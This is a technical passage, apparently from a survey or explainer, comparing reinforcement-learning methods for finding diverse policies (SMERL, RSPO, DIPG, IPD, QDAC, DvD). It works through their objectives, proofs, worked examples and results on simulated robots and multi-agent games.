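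| Task | Returns of the five policies | A tenth below the best | Policies that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Goal | −86.3, −87.2, −133.1, −77.0, −72.3 | −79.5 | 2 |
| Walker-Velocity | 894.2, 854.6, 793.8, 853.5, 856.3 | 804.8 | 4 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 663.9, 658.0, 612.6, 630.0, 630.8 | 597.5 | 5 |

Eleven of the fifteen policies have returns within 10% of the best one's. This check is approximate, because SMERL's actual minimum return depended on the baseline, whose return may have been lower. The returns are also noisy. For example, the half-cheetah policy that scored −133.1 scored −79.1 with a low obstacle in its way.

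### Training, then trying each policy once

After the baseline run has set the floor, training repeats these steps:

1. As in DOMiNO, the agent draws z at random and acts as that policy for a whole episode.
2. It adds up the episode's extrinsic rewards and compares the total with the floor.
3. It gives every step its extrinsic reward, and adds the weighted discriminator reward if the total reached the floor.
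4. SAC updates the policy network to increase this combined reward.
5. The discriminator learns to predict z from the visited states, including those from episodes below the floor.

In a new environment, the agent stops learning, runs each policy for one episode, and keeps the policy with the highest return. With five policies this takes only five episodes, but it requires a reward signal in the new environment, and a single lucky episode can determine which policy the agent keeps.

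An experiment with a point mass shows most clearly what SMERL learns. The point mass is a dot that moves around a square arena with sides of length 4. It starts in one corner and has to come within 0.5 of a goal near the opposite one, and its reward is minus its distance to the goal. Kumar and colleagues trained SMERL and plain SAC with six values of z each. SMERL's six policies took distinct paths, each keeping to its own from one episode to the next, while nearly all of SAC's trajectories went straight to the goal. SAC also received z as an input, so that input alone doesn't account for the variety in SMERL's paths.

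The discriminator reward suits this task well. All six policies start in the same place, where the discriminator can do no better than chance, and they finish close together, so they have to separate in between. In a two-dimensional arena, visiting different positions means taking a different route, but a half-cheetah can visit different states just by holding a leg at a slightly different angle. Eysenbach and colleagues note that a slight difference can be enough to tell two DIAYN skills apart without making them meaningfully diverse.

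### What the policies miss before they are good

SMERL gives no diversity reward for poor episodes, so the agent goes without it while still looking for a solution. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) compared this switch with adding the diversity reward to the extrinsic reward, using DIAYN and one other source of diversity reward. In a task where a simulated four-legged robot had to get around a trap, the methods that added the rewards eventually found a way, but the SMERL methods did not. This is probably because the first attempts to go around the trap earn little extrinsic reward, so SMERL gives them no diversity reward.

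Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce*, argue that adding a diversity reward to the task reward harms exploration. The discriminator cannot recognise policies in states it has never seen, so an agent that enters new states loses diversity reward immediately, while the task reward may come much later or not at all. The agent might also learn to reach for several different wrong targets. Their method looks for distinct patterns in human demonstrations, trains a policy to imitate each pattern, and then improves the policies with task reward alone. The argument is strongest for tasks like theirs, which give a reward only on success. The trap experiment shows that a diversity reward can also help when the extrinsic reward has led the search into a dead end.

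In *Many Ways to Succeed*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train robot controllers that turn camera images and natural-language instructions into movements. They run the controller several times under the same conditions and give each successful run a bonus for differing from the other runs. Failed runs get no bonus. They align the runs in time before comparing them, so a change of speed alone counts for little. Because each run either succeeds or fails, the method needs no baseline return.

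Li and colleagues also present a proof that the bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, but their formula for the total bonus casts doubt on this. Suppose success earns 1, the bonus has weight 0.5, and discounting is negligible. A controller that always succeeds in the same way earns 1. One that succeeds in nine runs out of ten, with an average diversity score of 0.5 in those nine, earns 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.125, so the less reliable controller earns more. SMERL's switch has the same weakness because it is also applied to each episode separately. A large enough bonus in the episodes that reach the floor can make up for those that don't.

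### Which changes the theory covers

Kumar and colleagues also describe the altered environments in which SMERL should work. Their theory assumes a finite number of states and actions. Write M for the training environment. An altered environment M′ belongs to the robustness set if its best policy meets two conditions:

- in M, its return is within ε of the best
- it produces the same trajectories, with the same probabilities, in M and M′

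In the delivery robot example with ε = 2, if a flood closes routes A and B, route C becomes the best. C's return in the original environment is within 2 of the best, and the flood doesn't affect C, so the flooded environment is in the set. If the flood also closes C, only D remains. D's original return is 8 below the best, so that environment is outside the set. If snow slows the robot on every road, the environment is also outside the set, because no route produces the same trajectory as before.

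A second set, the policy set, contains every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in a given state) whose return in M is within ε of the best. Four propositions connect the policy set and the robustness set to SMERL's objective.

Proposition 1 states that the best policy for any environment in the robustness set belongs to the policy set, which follows almost directly from the definitions. Proposition 2 states the converse, that every policy in the policy set is the best one for some environment in the robustness set. The published proof of Proposition 2 changes how the environment responds to actions without showing that the trajectories stay the same. A simpler argument fills this gap by changing only the reward, giving the agent a reward of 1 whenever it acts as the chosen policy would and 0 otherwise. The chosen policy is then the best, and its trajectories are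 unchanged because the environment responds to actions as before.

Proposition 3 replaces the worst-case problem over unseen environments with a problem defined in M. The new problem is to learn a set of policies that contains, for every near-optimal policy, one that gives high probability to the same trajectories. Proposition 4 states that maximising mutual information subject to the return floor also solves this problem. Its proof assumes that actions have deterministic effects and that there are at least as many values of z as near-optimal policies.

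That second assumption is very hard to satisfy. Ten states and two actions give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies, and if a tenth of them are near-optimal, SMERL would need about 100 values of z. The experiments used five or six, in tasks with continuous movements. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that with fewer values, judging which policies are worth keeping requires a measure of distance between trajectories.

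More values of z may not help much either. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, studied the mutual information between policies and single states, without a reward floor. When this information is at its maximum, every policy in use is equally far from their average, and each added policy constrains where that average can lie. Except in special cases, these constraints allow at most as many distinct policies as there are states. In the example above, that limit is ten, although up to 1,024 policies could each be the best for some reward. Proposition 4 is consistent with this limit because it concerns whole trajectories. SMERL's algorithm uses single states, and a reward floor only narrows the range of allowed policies, so the same limit should apply to it.

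The requirement of identical trajectories rules out many ordinary changes. An obstacle can meet it by blocking some paths and leaving others clear. Even a jump over the obstacle qualifies if the robot never touches it, because the robot would move the same way without the obstacle. Kumar and colleagues also tested SMERL by pushing on a joint or disabling motors for part of an episode. They treat small disturbances of this kind as meeting the requirement, but a push on a joint changes the movement of nearly any policy, so the requirement can hold only approximately.

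A reviewer of the paper by Kumar and colleagues doubted that the assumption was realistic and expected the method to work only in environments fairly similar to the original. Kumar and colleagues expect the assumption to hold for local changes, such as a few new obstacles, and report that SMERL does worse as the best policy for the new environment becomes less suited to the original. The 2022 comparison of skill-discovery methods similarly found that SMERL did better than summing the rewards under small disturbances, but not necessarily under extreme ones.

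## What changes when difference is the constraint and reward the objective?

RSPO reverses the roles that reward and difference play in DOMiNO and SMERL. It trains its policies in sequence, and each new one solves this problem:

maximise R(π) subject to D(π, πⱼ) ≥ δ for every earlier policy πⱼ

D measures how much two policies differ, and δ is the novelty threshold. The first policy has no predecessors, so it is trained with ordinary PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move a policy. Each finished policy stays fixed and serves as a reference for later ones. Zhou and colleagues prefer this to a joint search because it trains only one policy at a time, while a joint search typically needs a large population. A user can also keep adding policies without choosing a number in advance.

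### The cost of choosing one at a time

A search that takes the best policy first may leave only poor options for the second. Suppose five policies lie on a line at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with returns of 3, 9, 10, 9 and 3, and we want two that are at least 2 apart. A search that chooses both together picks −1 and 1, for a total return of 18. A search that chooses one at a time takes 0 first, then 2 or −2, for a total of 13. If we halve the threshold to 1, the one-at-a-time search takes 0 and then 1 or −1, for a total of 19.

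*Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023), which introduced RSPO's successor SIPO, proves that this works in general. Choosing policies one at a time with half the threshold yields at least as much total reward as the best joint solution at the full threshold. Each chosen policy rules out only those within δ/2 of it, and at most one policy in the joint solution can be that close, because two would be less than δ apart. The proof requires D to behave like an ordinary distance, which RSPO's measure does not.

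The constraint can also produce a policy that isn't a local optimum. RSPO aims for local optima, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the best allowed policy may lie exactly at the minimum distance δ from an earlier one, where moving slightly closer to the earlier policy would improve the return. In a hypothetical one-dimensional example, the return at position x is 10 − x² around the first policy and 8 − (x − 4)² around a second peak at position 4. With δ = 1, the best allowed policy is at position 1, with a return of 9, and is a worse version of the first. Any threshold between about 1.4 and 4 gives the second peak, but a threshold of 5 excludes that peak and gives a policy at position 5, with a return of 7. Zhou and colleagues say that a suitable δ often avoids the problem, but choosing one requires some idea of how far apart the local optima are.

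### Cross-entropy in place of KL divergence

RSPO measures difference by cross-entropy. It runs the new policy and adds up how unlikely each of its actions would have been under an earlier policy:

D(π, πⱼ) = average over episodes of π of [ −Σ log πⱼ(a|s) ]

For example, suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay where it is. In every state, the earlier policy moves right with probability 0.9 and takes each of the other four actions with probability 0.025. Each move to the right adds 0.11 to the sum, and any other action adds 3.69.

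The more common measure is KL divergence, which equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the new policy (the randomness of its actions). Maximising KL divergence therefore also rewards a policy for being predictable. On the grid, a policy that always moves up and a policy that chooses evenly among the four actions other than right both have a cross-entropy of 3.69 per step, but their KL divergences are 3.69 and 2.30, so maximising KL divergence favours the one that always moves up. Zhou and colleagues left the entropy term out because an agent needs some randomness to discover better actions.

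The same cross-entropy can indicate different degrees of difference depending on the earlier policy, so RSPO sets a separate threshold for each one. The threshold is the cross-entropy between a fully random policy and the earlier one, multiplied by a coefficient c. Zhou and colleagues write this coefficient as α, but it is unrelated to the optimality ratio. They used values from 0.3 to 1.1, with 0.6 for two grid games. In the example, a random policy has a cross-entropy of 2.97 per step, so c = 0.6 gives a threshold of 1.78, and the new policy has to do something other than move right on nearly half its steps.

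Cross-entropy has a weakness here, because a policy's cross-entropy with itself is its own entropy rather than zero. If the earlier policy moved right only half the time and divided the rest evenly, an exact copy of it would score 1.39 per step and pass the threshold of 1.08. Trained policies are usually less random than that, but when one isn't, the constraint does little to rule out copies of it.

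In a test on a simulated humanoid, c = 0.5 accepted almost every episode at the start, and the second policy ended up much like the first. Values of 1.5 and 2 rejected so many episodes that the agent spent a long time exploring. Zhou and colleagues recommend starting at 1 and adjusting c until the share of accepted episodes dips early in training and then returns smoothly to 100%.

### Filtering episodes and switching rewards

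One way to enforce the constraint is to add each cross-entropy to the objective with its own weight. Zhou and colleagues argue against this because cross-entropy adds a term at every step and can change which policies are locally optimal. Reducing the weights during training would help, but each earlier policy still adds another weight to tune, as well as noise, because the agent can only estimate cross-entropy from sampled episodes.

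RSPO instead filters individual episodes. It compares each episode with every earlier policy and keeps the episode's extrinsic reward only if the episode meets the difference threshold for each one. This is stricter than a constraint on average difference, which a policy could satisfy by repeating an old strategy in half its episodes and doing something very different in the other half. RSPO would give no extrinsic reward for the episodes that repeat the old strategy.

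Zhou and colleagues prove that maximising the filtered reward solves this stricter problem, given three assumptions:

- episodes have a fixed length and no negative rewards
- several equally good global optima exist, far enough apart to satisfy the thresholds
- every episode of an optimal policy earns some reward

Negative rewards would be a problem because a rejected episode counts as 0, which is better than a negative return. Adding a constant to every reward fixes this when episodes have a fixed length. The second assumption is harder to satisfy. It limits the proof to policies that tie for best, but most of the strategies in the experiments have different returns. Zhou and colleagues leave the theory for policies with different returns to future work.

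Filtering alone can discard most of the data early in training. RSPO therefore gives rejected episodes a diversity reward, weighted by λ, for each earlier policy they resemble too closely. SMERL does the reverse, giving the diversity reward only to good episodes.

If λ, the weight on the diversity reward, is too large, the agent can earn more by failing the test. Suppose there is one earlier policy, the threshold is 10, and accepted episodes earn 5. A rejected episode can collect almost 10λ in diversity reward, so at λ = 1 the best plan is to stay just below the threshold. At λ = 0.1, a rejected episode collects less than 1, and the agent does better by passing. The proof for the switching version therefore holds only when λ is small enough.

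The diversity reward comes in two forms:

- The **behaviour-driven** reward is −log πⱼ(a|s), the same quantity that the filter adds up, so it pushes the policy directly towards acceptance. It can also reward changes of action that make no visible difference to the strategy.
- The **reward-driven** form uses a network that learns to predict extrinsic reward from the experience of an earlier policy. The new policy earns the squared error of the prediction, which tends to be large where the earlier policy rarely went.

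RSPO uses the behaviour-driven reward by default and adds the reward-driven one in harder tasks. With many earlier policies, the number of diversity rewards per episode can fluctuate and destabilise training. In runs of ten or more policies, Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced each yes-or-no test in the diversity reward with the share of recent episodes that passed it.

### Counting strategies in games

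In some tasks the local optima are known, so researchers can count how many a method finds. In one such task, 4-Goals, an agent starts in the middle of a square and earns a reward for touching any of four landmarks. Zhou and colleagues designed the hardest version so that the best option is the hardest to discover. Its landmarks appear at random positions, are 2, 1, ½ and ¼ times the normal size, and give rewards of 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, respectively.

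RSPO found all four landmarks within four policies at every difficulty level, even without a diversity reward for rejected episodes. In the hardest version, no other method learned to reach the smallest landmark. A variant that removed the filter and added the behaviour-driven reward to every episode got only as far as the landmark with a reward of 1.1. The filter therefore seems to matter more than the diversity reward in this task.

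Monster-Hunt needs both. The game comes from *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang et al., 2021). Two agents share a grid of 25 squares with two apples and a monster that moves towards whichever agent is closer. An apple is worth 1 or 2 points (the RSPO paper gives both figures). An agent that meets the monster alone loses 2 points, but if both agents meet it together, each gains 5. Hunting is riskier than eating apples because it depends on the other agent. Tang et al. report that standard policy-gradient algorithms always converged to the same equilibrium, with a sub-optimal payoff for every player, even with the best exploration techniques.

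Across 20 policies, RSPO found agents that ate apples, agents that waited together for the monster in a corner or at an edge, and agents that chased it together, which is the best strategy. Repeated runs of PPO found only apple-eating, as did DIPG. Zhou and colleagues then removed parts of RSPO, and none of the reduced versions learned to chase the monster. Without any diversity reward, the share of accepted episodes stayed low throughout training. The behaviour-driven reward alone was not enough either. Agents can wait in many places for similar returns, and the reward-driven bonus helps them move beyond these waiting strategies.

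In Escalation, also by Tang et al., two agents each earn 1 point when they step onto a light together, and the light then moves to a neighbouring square. If only one of them follows it, that agent loses 0.9 points for every step of cooperation so far, and the game ends. Stopping together after any number of steps is an equilibrium. The second policy RSPO found already cooperated for as long as possible, and ten policies covered 7.7 different equilibria on average.

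Zhou and colleagues also ran PGA-MAP-Elites, which combines the grid of MAP-Elites with gradient-based training. They defined the grid by the nearest landmark for 4-Goals and by the number of cooperative steps for Escalation. The table gives the average number of distinct strategies over three runs.

| Task | PGA-MAP-Elites | RSPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4-Goals, easy | 4 | 4 |
| 4-Goals, medium | 1.6 | 4 |
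| 4-Goals, hard | 1.2 | 4 |
| Escalation | 10 | 7.7 |

PGA-MAP-Elites did better than RSPO in Escalation, where each cell of its grid corresponded to exactly one equilibrium. RSPO had to find the equilibria from the reward alone. In the hardest version of 4-Goals, many of the policies PGA-MAP-Elites stored had not finished learning, and its best reward was 0.98, compared with 1.30 for RSPO. Zhou and colleagues did not try PGA-MAP-Elites on Monster-Hunt or StarCraft II because they had no good way to define the features there.

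The StarCraft II experiments used two small battles. In the harder one, the agents control two colossi, large walking machines that can step over cliffs, against 64 zerg. RSPO trained six policies, each with a different strategy, and the median win rate was 98.4%. In one strategy, the colossi shot from the top of a cliff while the enemies wandered below. In another, one colossus blocked a mountain pass and drew the attacks while the other fired from a distance. When every method trained four policies, RSPO produced four strategies in each battle, while the others produced two or three in the harder battle and one to three in the easier one. These counts depend on people's judgement of recorded battles, because population diversity scores did not distinguish the methods.

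### Two earlier methods

Masood and Doshi-Velez were already finding policies one at a time in 2019. Their method, DIPG, has no threshold. It adds a weighted diversity term to the return, based on the most similar earlier policy. The term is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares episodes in pairs:

MMD² = similarity within π + similarity within πⱼ − 2 · similarity between π and πⱼ

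DIPG averages each similarity over pairs of episodes and can base it on states, actions or both, in the order they occurred. It could therefore distinguish the two robots that patrol a square in opposite directions, which SMERL's discriminator cannot do from single states. In a simple navigation task with four equally good goals, four DIPG policies reached all four. In 4-Goals, which has random landmarks, DIPG did no better than repeated runs of PPO. Zhou and colleagues suggest that comparing states is less effective when the states vary so much between episodes.

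DIPG's healthcare task used records of 9,860 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. The four resulting policies chose doses of fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. All four had an estimated value of about 9.33, compared with 9.29 for the clinicians' own decisions, but they chose different treatments. One nearly always combined a low dose of vasopressors with a medium dose of fluids, and two others chose higher vasopressor doses more often. Reward gave no basis for choosing among them, so Masood and Doshi-Velez propose showing all four to clinicians. The values are estimates from past records, so they are weak evidence that the treatments would work equally well.

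Sun, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Novel Policy Seeking with Constrained Optimization*, replaced the weighted sum of reward and novelty with a threshold on novelty. They observe that a new policy starts out random, so it is already very different from any trained policy and has to become more like the trained ones to perform well. A constant reward for novelty hinders this. In their formulation, novelty matters only when the new policy comes too close to an earlier one.

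Their main method, Interior Policy Differentiation (IPD), keeps a running average during each episode of how much the new policy's actions differ from those the earlier policies would take in the same states. If the average falls below the threshold after the first few steps, the episode ends. The agent loses the reward it could have earned in the remaining steps, so it learns to stay different from the earlier policies. This, too, relies on rewards being mostly positive, because an agent accumulating negative rewards would benefit from ending the episode early. A second method, CTNB, lets the episode continue and pushes the policy towards novelty only while its difference is below the threshold.

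Sun and colleagues trained ten ordinary PPO policies on each of three simulated robots, and then ten new policies with each method. These are the average returns:

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, different random seeds | 1292 | 2196 | 1127 |
| Weighted sum | 1253 | 1992 | 1091 |
| CTNB | 1721 | 2405 | 1251 |
| IPD | 2536 | 2282 | 1875 |

The constraint raised returns here, although returns varied widely among policies. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the PPO policies tended to get stuck in the same local optimum, in which the robot leapt as far as it could and ended the episode. The constraint forced later policies to avoid that behaviour, and they learned a better one. The threshold was also mild, since it equalled the average difference between PPO policies trained with different random seeds. When Sun and colleagues raised it far enough, returns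 fell. Zhou and colleagues add that IPD learns nothing from the part of an episode it cuts off, and they expect the method to need too much data in harder tasks.

### Asking for a particular behaviour

RSPO requires a new policy to be different but leaves the kind of difference open. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* presents a method, QDAC, in which the user requests a behaviour z as a vector of expected features, and one latent-conditioned policy maximises return while matching it:

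maximise R(π_z) subject to ‖ψ(π_z) − z‖ ≤ δ

Here δ is the largest error allowed, so the constraint keeps the policy close to a target instead of far from its predecessors. If the features record which feet touch the ground, the target z = (0.1, 0.6) means that a two-legged robot should have its first foot on the ground 10% of the time and its second 60%. Diversity comes from using many different targets.

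QDAC trains one network to predict return and another to predict successor features. As in DOMiNO, a learned weight between 0 and 1 balances the two goals, which here are maximizing return and matching the requested behavior. QDAC's weight depends on both the state and the request, so it can favor matching more strongly when the requested behavior is harder to achieve.

Predicting averages is essential for some requests. Suppose the user wants a foot on the ground 30% of the time. At any moment the foot is either down (1) or up (0), so the error is 0.7 when it is down and 0.3 when it is up. An agent that minimises the error at each step will therefore never put the foot down. The experiments confirm this. A version of QDAC without successor features could match only requests for each foot to be always or never on the ground.

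On six walking and running tasks, QDAC achieved 15% more diverse behaviours and 38% higher performance than the other methods in the comparison. It could also follow requests that ran against the task, such as making a four-legged robot move backwards when the reward was for moving forwards. The comparison left out DOMiNO and SMERL, which do not take requests. Tests on altered bodies and environments did include them. In those tests, the version of QDAC that learns a model of its environment jumped higher hurdles than any other method but did slightly worse than DOMiNO when gravity changed. The main limitation is that a person has to choose the features, and QDAC can only vary behaviour along those features.

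### The dispute over reward floors

None of these methods limits how far returns can fall. Zhou and colleagues trained five RSPO policies in turn on each of four simulated robots and report these returns, averaged over three runs:

| Robot | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 2343 | 1790 | 1710 | 859 | 1194 |
| Hopper | 1741 | 1690 | 1428 | 1349 | 841 |
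| Walker2d | 1668 | 1627 | 1258 | 1275 | 1040 |
| Humanoid | 3146 | 3148 | 3118 | 3072 | 2707 |

The fourth half-cheetah policy earns 37% of what the first earns. An optimality ratio of 0.9 would require later policies to earn at least 90% of the first policy's return, and only 5 of the 16 later averages would qualify, three of them for the humanoid. The averages are rough, since returns varied a lot between runs, but on every robot the fifth policy earns less than the first. Zhou and colleagues say a later policy may be sub-optimal because the search has already found all the nearly optimal ones.

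RSPO's half-cheetah policies also had the highest population diversity of any tested on that robot, at 0.359, followed by DvD's at 0.275. Zhou and colleagues give returns only for RSPO, so it is unclear how much reward the other methods gave up for their diversity.

The case against a reward floor rests on games with several equilibria. In Monster-Hunt, a floor close to the return from chasing the monster would probably exclude apple-eating, even though apple-eating is a stable way to play. An agent that must cooperate with strangers will need to handle partners who play this way. Zhou and colleagues argue that analysing rational behaviour in a game can require all of its equilibria, including those with low returns. Fu and colleagues repeat the objection and accept sub-optimal strategies for diversity.

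The floor also depends on the estimate of R⋆. In the hardest version of 4-Goals, the best return is 1.3, so a ratio of 0.9 sets the floor at 1.17 and excludes the two largest landmarks. If the estimate comes from an ordinary run that found only the largest landmark, the floor is 0.9 and all four qualify. An estimate that is too low still allows the better strategies but doesn't help the agent find them. SMERL learned only non-cooperative strategies in Monster-Hunt and Escalation, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to returns too low to switch on its diversity reward.

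Masood and Doshi-Velez take the opposite view, that diversity is meaningful only among policies good enough to solve the task consistently. Their view is more convincing for robots than for games. Someone who needs a fast robot has no use for a gait that earns 37% of the best return. But a low-reward equilibrium may still describe how other players will behave, because none of them gains by changing strategy alone. It makes sense to require a minimum return when the policies are meant to replace one another, but not when they are meant to show the different ways a game might go.

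Searching without a floor on return and discarding the poor policies afterwards can give a worse result than searching with the floor. In the delivery example, the search with a novelty threshold of 3 went straight from route A to D, the poor route. Discarding D leaves only A, although B and C were both within a fifth of the best return.

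## What does a determinant measure that pairwise distances miss?

DOMiNO compares each policy with its nearest neighbour, and RSPO compares a new policy with each earlier one. DvD (Diversity via Determinants; Parker-Holder et al., 2020) gives the whole population a single score, which is zero if any two members are identical. It trains all the policies together to maximise the sum of their returns plus λ times this score.

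### From actions to a determinant

DvD describes a policy by its actions rather than by the states it visits. The algorithm samples some states, records what each policy would do in them, and joins each policy's actions into a vector called its behavioural embedding. The main experiments use 20 states, so a policy for a robot with six motors has a vector of 120 numbers. The embedding needs no hand-picked features, and in two test tasks, changing the number of states or the way they were picked had little effect on the reward.

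A kernel then turns the distance d between two embeddings into a similarity k. DvD normally uses the squared exponential kernel:

k = exp(−d² / 2l²)

Identical policies have a similarity of 1, and the similarity approaches 0 as they separate. The length-scale l controls how fast it falls. Population diversity is the determinant of the matrix of all these similarities. For two policies, the matrix has 1s on its diagonal and k in the other two places, so

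population diversity = 1 − k²

With l = 1, the determinant for two policies is 0 if they are identical, 0.63 at a distance of 1, and 0.98 at a distance of 2. Moving them further apart barely increases it, because it can't exceed 1.

We can also picture each policy as an arrow of length 1, with k as the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The determinant is then the squared volume of the slanted box with these arrows as edges. Two arrows at right angles span a square of area 1, and the area shrinks to zero as the angle between them does.

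Parker-Holder and colleagues took the idea from determinantal point processes, which physicists first used to model particles that repel one another. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) explains that such a process draws a random subset from a collection, with probability proportional to the determinant of the subset's similarity matrix. Similar items therefore rarely appear together. DvD uses the determinant only as a score to maximise and doesn't draw subsets.

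### Three policies, two of them alike

For three policies with pairwise similarities a, b and c, the determinant is

1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc

If policies 1 and 2 are identical, then a = 1, and their similarities to policy 3 are equal, so b = c. The expression becomes 1 − 1 − 2b² + 2b² = 0, however far away policy 3 is.

To compare this with other scores, suppose each embedding is a single number. Policy 1 is at 0, policy 3 is at 4, and policy 2 moves from the midpoint towards policy 1. The length-scale is 1.

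| Position of policy 2 | Average distance | Average of 1 − k | DOMiNO's score | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.91 | 6.0 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 0.79 | 5.5 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 7.6 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 8.0 | 0 |

The average distance never changes, because policy 2 moves away from policy 3 as fast as it approaches policy 1. Averaging 1 − k works better because the similarity k levels off with distance, but a population with a duplicate still gets about two thirds of the maximum. DOMiNO's score is highest when two policies coincide, because the squared distance from policy 3 to its nearest neighbour grows from 4 to 16. Its training rule would still separate the two policies once they differ slightly, and policy 2 would end up in the middle.

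Parker-Holder and colleagues make the same point with the small decision process that has five optimal policies. They write each policy as a pair of actions: (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). These are the corners of a square and its centre. The summed distance between all pairs, divided by five, is 3.86. If a second copy of (1, 1) replaces the policy at the centre, this score rises to 4.10, because a corner is farther from the other corners than the centre is. The determinant, with l = 1, drops from 0.54 to 0. (The counterexample in the paper lists only four policies, but it works once the missing corner is added.)

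The paper also argues that a determinant detects a subtler kind of redundancy, in which the embeddings are all far apart but lie in a low-dimensional space. This is true for a dot-product kernel, but not in general for the squared exponential kernel that DvD uses in its main experiments. For example, the policies at 0, 2 and 4 in the table lie on a single line, yet their determinant is 0.96.

When all the policies are nearly alike, the determinant barely changes as they move apart. Two policies 0.1 apart have a determinant of about 0.01, but three policies all 0.1 apart have a determinant of only 0.00007. For two close policies, the determinant is roughly proportional to the squared distance between them. Parker-Holder and colleagues state that it is roughly proportional to the summed squared distances in populations of up to three, but these terms cancel when there are three policies.

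### Why a small weight never pays for a worse policy

The paper's main guarantee, Theorem 3.3, applies to a task with finitely many states and actions, where at least M distinct policies achieve the best return R and every other policy earns at least Δ less. For some positive λ, a population of M policies can maximise the DvD objective only if it consists of M distinct optimal policies.

The proof depends on the determinant being at most 1. A determinant is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues. Here the M eigenvalues are never negative, and they add up to M because every diagonal entry is 1. Their average is therefore 1, and non-negative numbers with an average of 1 cannot have a product above 1. This gives two bounds:

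- a population with at least one suboptimal policy scores at most M·R − Δ + λ
- a population of optimal policies scores at least M·R

If λ is smaller than Δ, a population of optimal policies always scores higher than one with a suboptimal member. For example, with three policies, R = 10, Δ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, a population with one suboptimal member scores at most 29.9, while three optimal policies score at least 30. Among populations of optimal policies, those with duplicates have a determinant of zero, so populations of distinct policies score higher.

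Parker-Holder and colleagues present this result as a reason to prefer determinants to pairwise distances, but the proof only requires a score that lies between 0 and 1 and is zero exactly when two policies coincide. The smallest distance between any two policies, capped at 1, would also work. The tabular example is better evidence, since maximizing average distance there selects a duplicate policy.

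The guarantee also needs the gap Δ, which disappears when returns vary continuously. Suppose a policy is a single number x with a return of 10 − x², and we want two policies. With l = 1, the best pair lies at equal distances on either side of 0:

| λ | Best pair | Return lost by each policy |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.42 and 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 5 | −0.76 and 0.76 | 0.58 |

A weight of 0.5 or less produces the same policy twice, and any larger weight lowers the return. Robots with continuous movements are like this, because a slight change in a joint's motion usually changes the return slightly. The gap also disappears in finite tasks if policies can act at random, because a policy can take a bad action with an arbitrarily small probability.

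DvD has no reward floor to limit the loss. In the delivery example, we can use the route features as embeddings and let the search choose the same route twice. With l = 1, the best pair depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Best pair | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.8 | A and A | 10 and 10 |
| 0.8 to 4.3 | A and B | 10 and 9.5 |
| 4.3 to 43 | A and C | 10 and 8 |
| 43 to 816 | B and C | 9.5 and 8 |
| above 816 | A and D | 10 and 2 |

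When the diversity term was plain distance, no value of λ selected route C. With the determinant, some values do, because the determinant is already close to 1 for A and C, and the extra distance to D adds almost nothing. This makes DvD less prone to extreme choices than other weighted sums, although a user who will accept returns of 8 but not 2 still can't express that limit directly. The ranges of λ also change with the length-scale.

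### Choosing the weight with a bandit

DvD adjusts λ during training, choosing between 0 and 0.5 at each update. It treats this choice as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, and uses a standard method called Thompson sampling:

1. For each value of λ, the algorithm keeps a count of successes and failures, which define a probability distribution over that value's success rate.
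2. It draws one random success rate from each distribution and uses the λ with the higher draw for the next update.
3. If the reward went up, it records a success for that λ, and otherwise a failure.

Suppose λ = 0.5 has six successes and two failures, while λ = 0 has three successes and five failures. With a uniform prior on each success rate, the estimates are 0.7 and 0.4. The draw for λ = 0.5 will usually be higher, but not always, so the algorithm keeps gathering evidence about both.

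The bandit counts higher reward as a success, but not greater diversity, so its success counts give no reason to keep λ at 0.5 if a varied population gets no more reward than a uniform one. DvD therefore uses difference mainly as a way to explore, whereas DOMiNO aims for a diverse set. The bandit also counts small and large improvements equally and assumes that success rates stay constant during training, a simplification Parker-Holder and colleagues acknowledge. In their tests, the adaptive weight did better than a fixed λ of 0.5 in all five environments.

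Later comparisons under the name DvD don't always include the bandit. For example, *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play* (2023) uses a determinant with a fixed weight of 0.01, the best of three values tried.

### Results on walls, two-way tasks and the humanoid

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested two versions of DvD. DvD-ES uses evolution strategies, which randomly change a policy's network weights and then move the weights towards the changes that scored well. It changes all the policies at once, then scores each policy by its own return and the changed population by its determinant. DvD-TD3 builds on TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and calculates the gradient of the diversity term directly.

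"Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning" compared DvD-ES with plain evolution strategies and with NSR-ES, which updates one policy at a time and rewards its average distance from the others. Updating policies separately can cause cycling, where policies keep abandoning good behaviours and moving into areas that others have just left.

In the simplest task, a point must reach a goal behind a wall, and its reward is minus its distance from the goal. If it heads straight for the goal, it gets stuck at the wall with a return of about −800. Going around the wall is worse at first but eventually earns more than −600. With five policies, DvD-ES solved the task in all 10 runs, while neither of the other methods got past the wall.

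The next tasks rewarded a simulated cheetah and a four-legged ant for running both forwards and backwards. DvD-ES, with three policies, learned both directions on both robots. Plain evolution strategies quickly learned to run the cheetah backwards but did poorly forwards, and learned nothing useful on the ant. Increasing DvD's population from three to five made the cheetah results worse. Theorem 3.3 assumes at least as many optimal policies as population members, but this task has only two main solutions, so the extra members probably either duplicate one or perform worse.

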